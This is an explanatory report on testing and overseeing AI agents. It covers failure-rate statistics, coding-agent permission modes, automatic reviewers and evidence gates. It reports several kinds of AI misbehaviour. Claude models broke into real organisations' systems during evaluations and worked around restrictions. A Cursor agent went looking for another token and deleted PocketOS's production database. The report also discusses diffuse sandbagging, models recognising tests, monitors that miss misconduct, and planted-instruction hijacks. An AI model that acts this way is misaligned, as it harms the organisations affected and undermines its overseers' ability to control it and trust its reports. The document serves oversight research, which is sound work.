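Testing a model before approving it can reveal faults that don't show in any single action. For example, a lending agent might slightly favour applicants with certain surnames but give a plausible reason for each refusal, which a person reviewing one application at a time would probably accept. Testers can submit 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the surname. If the agent approves 1,400 with one set of names and 1,300 with the other, the applicants' finances can't explain the gap. The bank could eventually find the same bias in its records of real loans, but only after turning people down unfairly.

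A model might also deliberately do slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, for example in safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) analyses this threat separately as "diffuse sandbagging". Approving each piece of work is a poor defence because every piece may look adequate. Testers are more likely to notice the problem if they can compare the model's work over thousands of tasks with what it can do when it tries.

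Some buyers can't properly test an agent themselves. A dental practice with nine employees may want an agent to pay its bills but have too few staff and invoices to run a proper trial. If a thorough test costs $300,000 and 10,000 small firms rely on the result, the cost is $30 per firm. Without a shared certificate, most of these firms would have to trust the vendor's advertising.

In a few cases, testing can be complete. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The full system looks up its advice in a table too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the simplified tables, then compared a network's answer with the table at every entry. Their better designs were right for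 at least 97% of entries. The researchers stored the correct answers for the rest in a smaller table, which the system consults before using the network. The combination gives the right advice for every entry.

This meets the standard of rule C5 in the Clark–Wilson model, which allows no exceptions for unusual inputs. It is possible because the inputs are a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's direction and the time until the two are closest, and the researchers rounded these numbers to a fixed grid. An agent that reads text has far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of twenty fragments. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, so they must rely on statistics.

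### What 3,000 perfect trials establish

Suppose a company tests an agent on 3,000 simulated actions and finds no mistakes. It plans to let the agent take 50,000 actions a day. Let *p* be the true chance that an action is a mistake, and assume that the trials are independent.

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were 1%, a run of 3,000 perfect trials would be almost impossible, so the company can rule that out. If *p* were 0.01%, the agent would pass the test about 74% of the time, so a perfect score says little against that rate. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give the agent a 5% chance of passing:

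(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "95% confidence" bound. For 3,000 trials it is one in 1,000, or up to 50 bad actions a day for an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day. The agent may take no bad actions, but the test can't distinguish that from 40 a day.

| Trials without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Bad actions still possible at 50,000 a day |
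|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 a day |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 a day |
| 55 million | 1 in 18 million | 1 a year |

A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 79 bad actions a day.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the approximate failure rates that various industries accept. For equipment used only occasionally, the strictest level in a common industrial standard is about one failure in 10,000 uses. An agent that barely met that standard would make five mistakes a day at this company, because it acts so often. For aircraft systems, the accepted rates range from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion.

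In 1993, two papers explained why testing can't demonstrate the lowest of these rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that a billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three times that long without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that if a system has run for a year without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running another year without failing.

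AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. At ten cents a trial, 55 million trials would cost $5.5 million, which a large developer could afford. The developer would also need to identify the bad actions reliably, which is harder than paying for the trials.

A separate check on each action can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the agent's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 and a checking program misses at most one bad action in 100. If the program's misses are independent of the agent's failures, at most one action in 100,000 is bad and gets through. Demonstrating that rate for the agent alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure. Demonstrating the two weaker rates takes about 3,000 such trials of the agent and 300 bad actions for the program to catch. Lohn notes that engineers build reliable systems from less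 reliable parts, if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned that nobody can safely assume independent failures for two programs that do the same job.

### When the trials stop being representative

The 3/n bound assumes that the agent's future work resembles its trials and that the agent stays the same. Lohn explains why these are bigger assumptions for AI than for ordinary software. The designer of conventional braking software decides in advance how the car will respond to its sensors, and a reviewer can read those decisions, whereas an AI system decides during use, after testing is over.

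Attackers can deliberately send inputs that trials on ordinary cases are unlikely to include. Suppose one invoice in ten million contains wording that makes the agent pay the wrong account. If all suppliers were honest, a company processing 50,000 invoices a day would receive such an invoice about every 200 days, and 3,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers the wording can put it in every invoice they send. An attacker with access to the same model can search for the wording by privately testing thousands of versions before sending one.

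The company can also make the assumption false by editing the agent's instructions. For example, after suppliers complain about late payments, someone might add a sentence telling the agent to avoid delays. The model is the same, but the agent may now pay bills that it would previously have questioned. Changing what a model is told can also make it behave more safely. When Anthropic replayed part of a security incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

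New tools create risks that the earlier trials could not have tested. An agent without email access cannot email a customer list to a stranger during its trials. If the company later connects an email account, those trials provide no evidence about whether the agent will leak data by email.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes a similar criticism of laws that select models by how much computing was used to train them. Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools and memory, or by having it try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work at the time of use. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover only the first model, although both have the same capability.

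Finally, vendors update their models. In one simulated exercise, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Another update could instead raise the rate. Restarting the count of trials after each update is safest, though results for a very similar version are still some guide.

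Test results carry over to unfamiliar situations to some extent. Lohn argues that image-recognition systems get worse gradually as their inputs depart from what they were trained on. But this offers little assurance against an attacker, who looks for inputs that break this pattern.

### Models that reached real systems

When testers are wrong about the operating conditions, a test can affect systems outside it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident, which an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

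In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its targets as real, but it continued in most reruns from earlier points in the test.

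The operating conditions differed from what people had assumed. The models could reach systems that the testers thought they couldn't. The safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products were absent, which is normal for such tests but left nothing to stop an attack. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic had also never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its checks before release gave no warning.

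The faulty setup was only part of the problem. In July, Anthropic thought the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they kept writing in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that they interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and it still took unauthorized actions.

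On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The mistaken assumption here was that a model would stop when it met a restriction.

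These incidents are better evidence against relying on a model's good behaviour than against testing, since Anthropic has added similar situations to its tests. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Checks during the attacks would probably have helped. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

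A law that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the four break-ins, which happened in tests of a kind that Anthropic runs before release. Government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance of noticing the faulty setup. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents as soon as December. However, The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests.

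### An outside opinion on a developer's certificate

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses "certification" more narrowly than this report does, to mean an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations. Under that definition, a developer cannot certify its own model, and there are hardly any detailed regulations on the most serious risks for a model to comply with.

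In its August risk report, Anthropic judged its own models. It argued, among other things, that they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about real use. The 3/n bound would also fail in that case, however many trials Anthropic ran.

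METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

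Approving a model because of what it can't do is reasonable for today's models, but this reason gets weaker as models become more capable. The approval needs another review whenever the developer improves the model or a customer gives it a powerful new tool.

The review was also limited. METR describes it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

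More access would not solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should first gather and publish much more evidence. Anthropic has agreed to something closer to this for METR's separate investigation of the four break-ins, which gives METR at least eight weeks to read transcripts from well outside the period of the incidents and to question employees, who may share confidential information.

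## Coding agents that ask permission

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software by editing files and running *commands*, short typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder's contents to erasing a disk. A programmer who uses an agent on their own computer must decide what it may do there without asking, however thoroughly the company has tested the model. Programmers may face hundreds of these decisions a day, so some of the best evidence on whether people can authorize actions one at a time comes from coding agents.

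### Permission modes

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent reads twenty files, edits three, runs the shop's tests, downloads a missing package, and sends the new code to the team's shared repository. Its *permission mode* determines how often it has to ask the programmer before acting.

| Mode | What decides | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
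| Prompt for each command | The programmer, every time | The agent asks about each edit, the tests, the download and the upload. |
| List of allowed commands | A rule the programmer set earlier | The tests run without a prompt because the programmer once clicked "always allow". |
| Permission for a session | One decision at the start | The agent asks once and then does everything. |
| Isolated workspace | The operating system, until the agent needs to leave the workspace | The agent asks only about the download and the upload. |
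| Automatic reviewer | A second model | The reviewer allows or blocks each risky step, and the programmer seldom hears about it. |

The isolated workspace, or *sandbox*, works whether or not the agent cooperates. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and can reach only approved internet addresses. The sandbox needs both limits because a hijacked agent could send out the programmer's passwords if it had free access to the internet, or alter the system and escape if it had free access to files. Like the FCC's power limit for weak transmitters, a sandbox restricts the harm an action can do, so fewer actions need permission, although the agent can still ruin anything inside the sandbox.

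Allowed commands and session permissions both cover a class of actions, and programmers often make that class much wider than they realise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or a similar language. Since a Python program can delete or upload files, such a rule permits almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions switched off.

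### What agents ask about

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 agent products as of April 2026, mainly from their public documentation. Fifteen asked people to approve actions while the agent was working. Most of these, including Claude Code, Cursor and Manus, asked about one command or tool call at a time. Devin asked the user to approve a plan and later the finished code. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, one approval could cover a whole session. Codex came closest to adjusting its questions to the risk, because it asked only when a command had to leave the sandbox.

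The finest-grained prompts also tended to give people the least information. A typical prompt for a single command showed the raw command on one line, and some products showed little more than "Allow this action?" Plans and side-by-side comparisons of changed files were much more informative but less common. However, someone who approves a plan to "tidy up the repository" could be authorizing the agent to delete a colleague's work.

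Permissions also tended to grow, because every click on "always allow" widened what an agent could do. Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported any way of narrowing permissions again.

PegasusAI Studio, a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers, has a more deliberate policy. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels. At "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", which works as follows:

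- The agent can read logs, events and documentation freely.
- It can edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking.
- It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, where it could otherwise change its own permission settings.
- It must ask before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

In one case, an agent was reproducing the first image of a black hole, and two runs failed because some of the software had not been built properly. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the software and resubmitted the job. The third run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages.

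Thareja and colleagues have not moved any kind of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction, so the website records what happens after each failed run. A class of actions with a good record could then get permission, much as a European payment provider with a low fraud rate can get an exemption. However, they had not yet collected user feedback, and most users so far were the system's developers and their collaborators.

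### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates could reflect *approval fatigue*, in which people who are asked very often stop examining the requests, but even a careful user would accept nearly all of them because most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence of fatigue is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented and only 3% of the individual requests. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they must at least have read them.

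Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

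Fatigue only partly explains why testers failed to refuse dangerous commands. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17% of them, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%.

The testers would have been a poor backup for the automatic reviewer. They refused six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the commands the reviewer missed than on the rest.

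The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and programmers would probably look harder at a command that threatened their own database. But programmers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the automatic reviewer. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. Its data from real use also favor automatic review, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is risky.

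Sandboxes greatly reduce the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer for Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues report an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone, and Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after their first 50 prompts.

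### Letting a second model decide

Wang and colleagues found no product in April that relied on a model to check actions against what the user wanted. This changed quickly. OpenAI released its automatic reviewer for Codex that month, and Anthropic made its own the default for most individual and team users from 14 August. Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. Reading, searching and edits inside the project go ahead without review.
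2. For anything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer. This removes one reason two similar models might make the same mistake.

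Codex's reviewer considers only requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature only replaces the human reviewer with an agent and does not change the sandbox's limits.

The developers have published these miss rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
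| Claude Code | Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Codex | Invented cases of exceeding instructions | Not published | 9.7% |
| Codex | Invented attacks using planted instructions | Not published | 0.7% |

Anthropic reports that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved, but OpenAI has not published the sample size. Since users approve nearly everything, some of those refusals may have been correct.

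### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

The number of misses depends on how many actions are dangerous, which the published rates do not reveal. Suppose it is 10 in 10,000. With Anthropic's figures:

harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40

dangerous actions allowed: 10 × 17% ≈ 1.7

About five in every six blocks would be false alarms. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm. If people reviewed the same actions and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, between eight and nine of every ten dangerous actions would get through.

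The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or between one and three missed dangerous actions in this example. Anthropic could reduce the misses by using only the quick first answer, which missed 6.6% of the same 52 cases. But the quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would mean about 850 false alarms instead of 40.

In the breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. In four cases the agent then found a safer way, and in three it stopped to ask the user. Even if all seven refusals were correct, a reviewer that catches 90.3% of dangerous requests would have received about eight of them and missed about one. This rough estimate assumes that the reviewer does as well on real requests as on invented ones, and it leaves out any damage done inside the sandbox.

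In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A good model can matter more than a good reviewer. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 with automatic review. But even without review, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with OpenAI's reviewer, at 5.83%, than those models did with none, though OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The results support certifying models,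 but a test of 72 scenarios can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Models deciding when to ask

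A company could avoid much of this machinery if the agent asked for permission when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with ten models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Qwen 3.6 27B.

Each model read 156 short scenarios and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent proposes moving an image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, in one version, and deleting it permanently in the other.

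The models agreed with the majority of three computer-science students in 51% to 73% of scenarios. A system can score well on this measure while mostly missing the differences that should matter. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that searched for risky words, and it scored 69%, better than eight of the ten models, even though it changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 main pairs.

All ten models became much less likely to act when the user had not requested the action. The effect of irreversibility varied more across models. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by between 17 and 63 percentage points. The students also often disagreed with one another, so some scenarios may have no right answer.

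When the models had to do the tasks with simulated tools, every model asked the user less often than it had when judging the same situations. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, and nobody mentioned permission in the second. But a company that certified a model by asking when it would seek permission could badly overestimate how often the model would do so when carrying out tasks.

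Written rules largely solved the problem. When a policy settled the answer, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly at least 97% of the time, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. So a company should probably write down when its agents must ask. If a rule is precise, ordinary software can often enforce it.

### Carrying out the answer

Asking permission is useful only if the answer controls what happens next. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 in a simulated online shop. Each model faced 100 situations twice, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. Deng and colleagues judged the results by the shop's records instead of the agent's own account.

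No model carried out a rejected action in 300 attempts, though by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions. GPT-6.1-Sol left four unfinished, Claude Haiku 5.5 left three, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all of its own. In one failure, GPT-6.1-Sol had approval for two cancellations but made only one, then asked again about the other. At least one unfinished action was more defensible, since the agent had stopped to have the customer confirm a price difference.

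The software around the models caused more trouble:

- When a user approved two cancellations in a single combined reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks, with every model.
- CrewAI, a framework for building agents, lost 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approvals but did not put the work back in the queue. It did respect all 672 rejections.
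- In Agno, another framework, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. A different payment then used up the reserve, and the transfer went ahead anyway in all four trials with each model.
- Among 59 comparable workflows published for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, four carried out the action after the user clicked "Reject". Three never checked the answer, and the fourth recorded the rejection as "Approved".

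No test of the language model alone would reveal these faults.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the AI agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

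Crane had given the agent a routine task in a *staging* environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. Notebookcheck reports that it did not stop to ask. It searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, but it permitted any operation, including deletion, according to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026). The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the database and its backups. It later admitted breaking the safety rules it had been given, Notebookcheck reports. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption before PocketOS recovered the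 data.

A certificate for the model would not have prevented this. Anthropic had already documented in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model could be overeager and take steps the user had not intended. A careful reader of that report would have known to limit the agent's access, but could not have learned from it that one of PocketOS's files contained a token with excessive permissions.

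A prompt for each command would have given Crane a chance to stop the deletion. But he would probably have seen a raw line of code, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous. An automatic reviewer such as Anthropic's might have blocked the agent when it searched for credentials, and again when it tried to delete the data. Going by the published rates, it would have been much more likely than a person to stop the agent, but not certain to. A sandbox would have blocked the request to Railway unless Crane had already approved Railway's address, which a programmer who uses the service every day might well have done.

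A token limited to managing web addresses would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent decided. So would a rule at Railway against deleting a database and its backups in the same request. Both checks apply to the action and work even if nobody is paying attention.

In an earlier case with a similar cause, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a development task in July 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configured so broadly that the agent could write to live systems.

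### Asking less often

The case against approving each action is that approval becomes a formality. People accept 97% of requests, and in the only controlled study here, participants missed 86% of the dangerous ones. The prompts may also do harm by leading people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If something goes wrong in a session that kept the prompts, the record will show that a person approved the action, which makes that person responsible for a decision they hardly made.

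The usual reply is that agents should ask only about consequential actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common design in which the system always blocks certain dangerous actions, always allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It judges each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. Based on the Codex figures, a person might be asked about only three actions in 10,000, which would leave them time to read each request properly.

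This reply is right about routine commands, but asking less often isn't enough. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, before they had seen many prompts. Some mechanism also has to identify the consequential actions, and the person is never asked about the ones it misses.

Permission prompts would be more useful if they asked about things only the user knows. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't infer a preference the user never expressed. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", only the user knows whether that includes the copies colleagues are using. Anthropic's reviewer makes most of its mistakes on this kind of question, and a person can answer it without expertise in spotting dangerous code. The prompt should therefore describe the consequence in plain words. Crane might have overlooked a long line of code on a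 busy day, but he would hardly have approved a prompt that read "Delete the live customer database and all its backups?"

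## Gates that check evidence before an agent acts

Only the user knows what "clean up old branches" was supposed to include. For many other actions, the facts that determine whether the agent should proceed are already in someone's records, and a person who clicks "approve" adds no information. Salfeld-Nebgen's June 2026 proposal is meant for these cases and requires the agent to collect signed evidence of those facts before acting.

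### Deploying a new feature

Suppose a coding agent has finished a new checkout page for an online shop and wants to put it in front of customers. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design the agent can't do this itself, because it has no password or token for the live system. Only a separate program, the hub, can change that system. The deployment works as follows:

1. The agent declares to the hub that it intends to deploy. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it requires.
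2. The agent asks three services for signed statements, or attestations. The testing service reports whether the tests passed and what share of the code they exercised. The review service reports approvals and unresolved comments, and the security scanner reports known weaknesses. Each service signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the statements. The hub checks that each signature is genuine, that each identifier matches the request, that nothing has expired and that nothing is missing.
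4. The hub applies the rule. The tests must have passed and exercised at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved, no comment may be unresolved, and the scan must show no critical or high-severity weakness.
5. If the rule is satisfied, the hub deploys the page or gives the agent a token that works only for this purpose.
6. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log where each entry depends on the earlier ones, so that anyone can detect a later alteration.

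The matching identifier stops the agent from reusing last week's test report. The expiry time limits how much can change between a check and the action, but doesn't rule out changes.

Salfeld-Nebgen calls the agent a courier because it carries evidence it can't create. A malicious web page might lead the agent to request a deployment, but the page can't give it the scanner's signing key. If the agent had its own password for the live system, the same page could lead it to skip the hub.

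Salfeld-Nebgen's other example is prescribing a controlled drug. The signed statements come from the patient's records, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the hub also requires a receipt for an earlier governed action, the release of the patient's medical records. Salfeld-Nebgen built a working demonstration but reports no trial of it.

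### 879 failed attacks on a test bank

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested a simpler gate against human attackers. Each agent has a signed list of what it may do, with limits such as permitted recipients and a maximum payment. The gate checks every tool call against this list before the call runs, and requires no attestations. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which makes the gate, and so had a commercial interest in the result.

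Volunteers tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize at the hardest of five levels. By March 2026, the gate that checked the agent's actions had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%), compared with none of 879 at the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy.

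But the gate was running at both levels, so it can't explain the difference. At the easiest level, it received 586 requests and refused five. The model itself stopped far more attacks at that level by not requesting a transfer in 202 attempts. At the hardest level, the agent had no permitted capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so removing the transfer tool would have protected the money just as well. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from narrower permissions rather than from judging individual transfers.

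The experiment provides some evidence that the gate enforces its policy. Some attackers convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the gate still blocked it. The gate also rejected 150 malformed requests at the hardest level. If the restrictions had only been instructions to the model, attackers would probably have persuaded it to ignore some of them, although Uchibeke did not test that.

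Nobody measured whether the gate blocked legitimate work. At the hardest level it blocked every transfer, so it would have blocked all legitimate ones too. A more useful test would let the agent pay three suppliers up to $500 each and count the thefts and the legitimate payments that failed. *APort Vault* (2026), a September follow-up, covers 14 models from 8 developers and varies how the gate works. It describes the March figure as a "single-tier live result".

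Speed was not a problem. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. At that rate, checking the 3,000 monthly invoices from the earlier example would take under three minutes.

### How much legitimate work gets through

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured how a gate affects both attacks and legitimate work. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which some material contains planted instructions.

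| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Rules only, refusing anything they don't clearly allow | Not measurably different from 2.7% | 42.7% |
| Rules, with doubtful cases held for a second opinion | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Strict rules stopped nearly all the attacks but also about half of the legitimate work. Hempel and colleagues recovered that work by postponing the difficult decisions. In their example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Many honest projects use hooks, so the rules don't settle whether to allow this one, and a gate that had to decide immediately would have to block honest hooks or risk admitting a malicious one. KAIROS instead puts the hook in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When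 the agent next saves, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The rules block that, and the reviewer discards the hook.

The reviewer in these tests was a language model, so a company that wants 85% of its work done rather than 43% again depends on a model's judgement and has to find out how often that model is wrong. A human could review the doubtful cases instead, but in Anthropic's study, people who had to approve commands one after another did badly.

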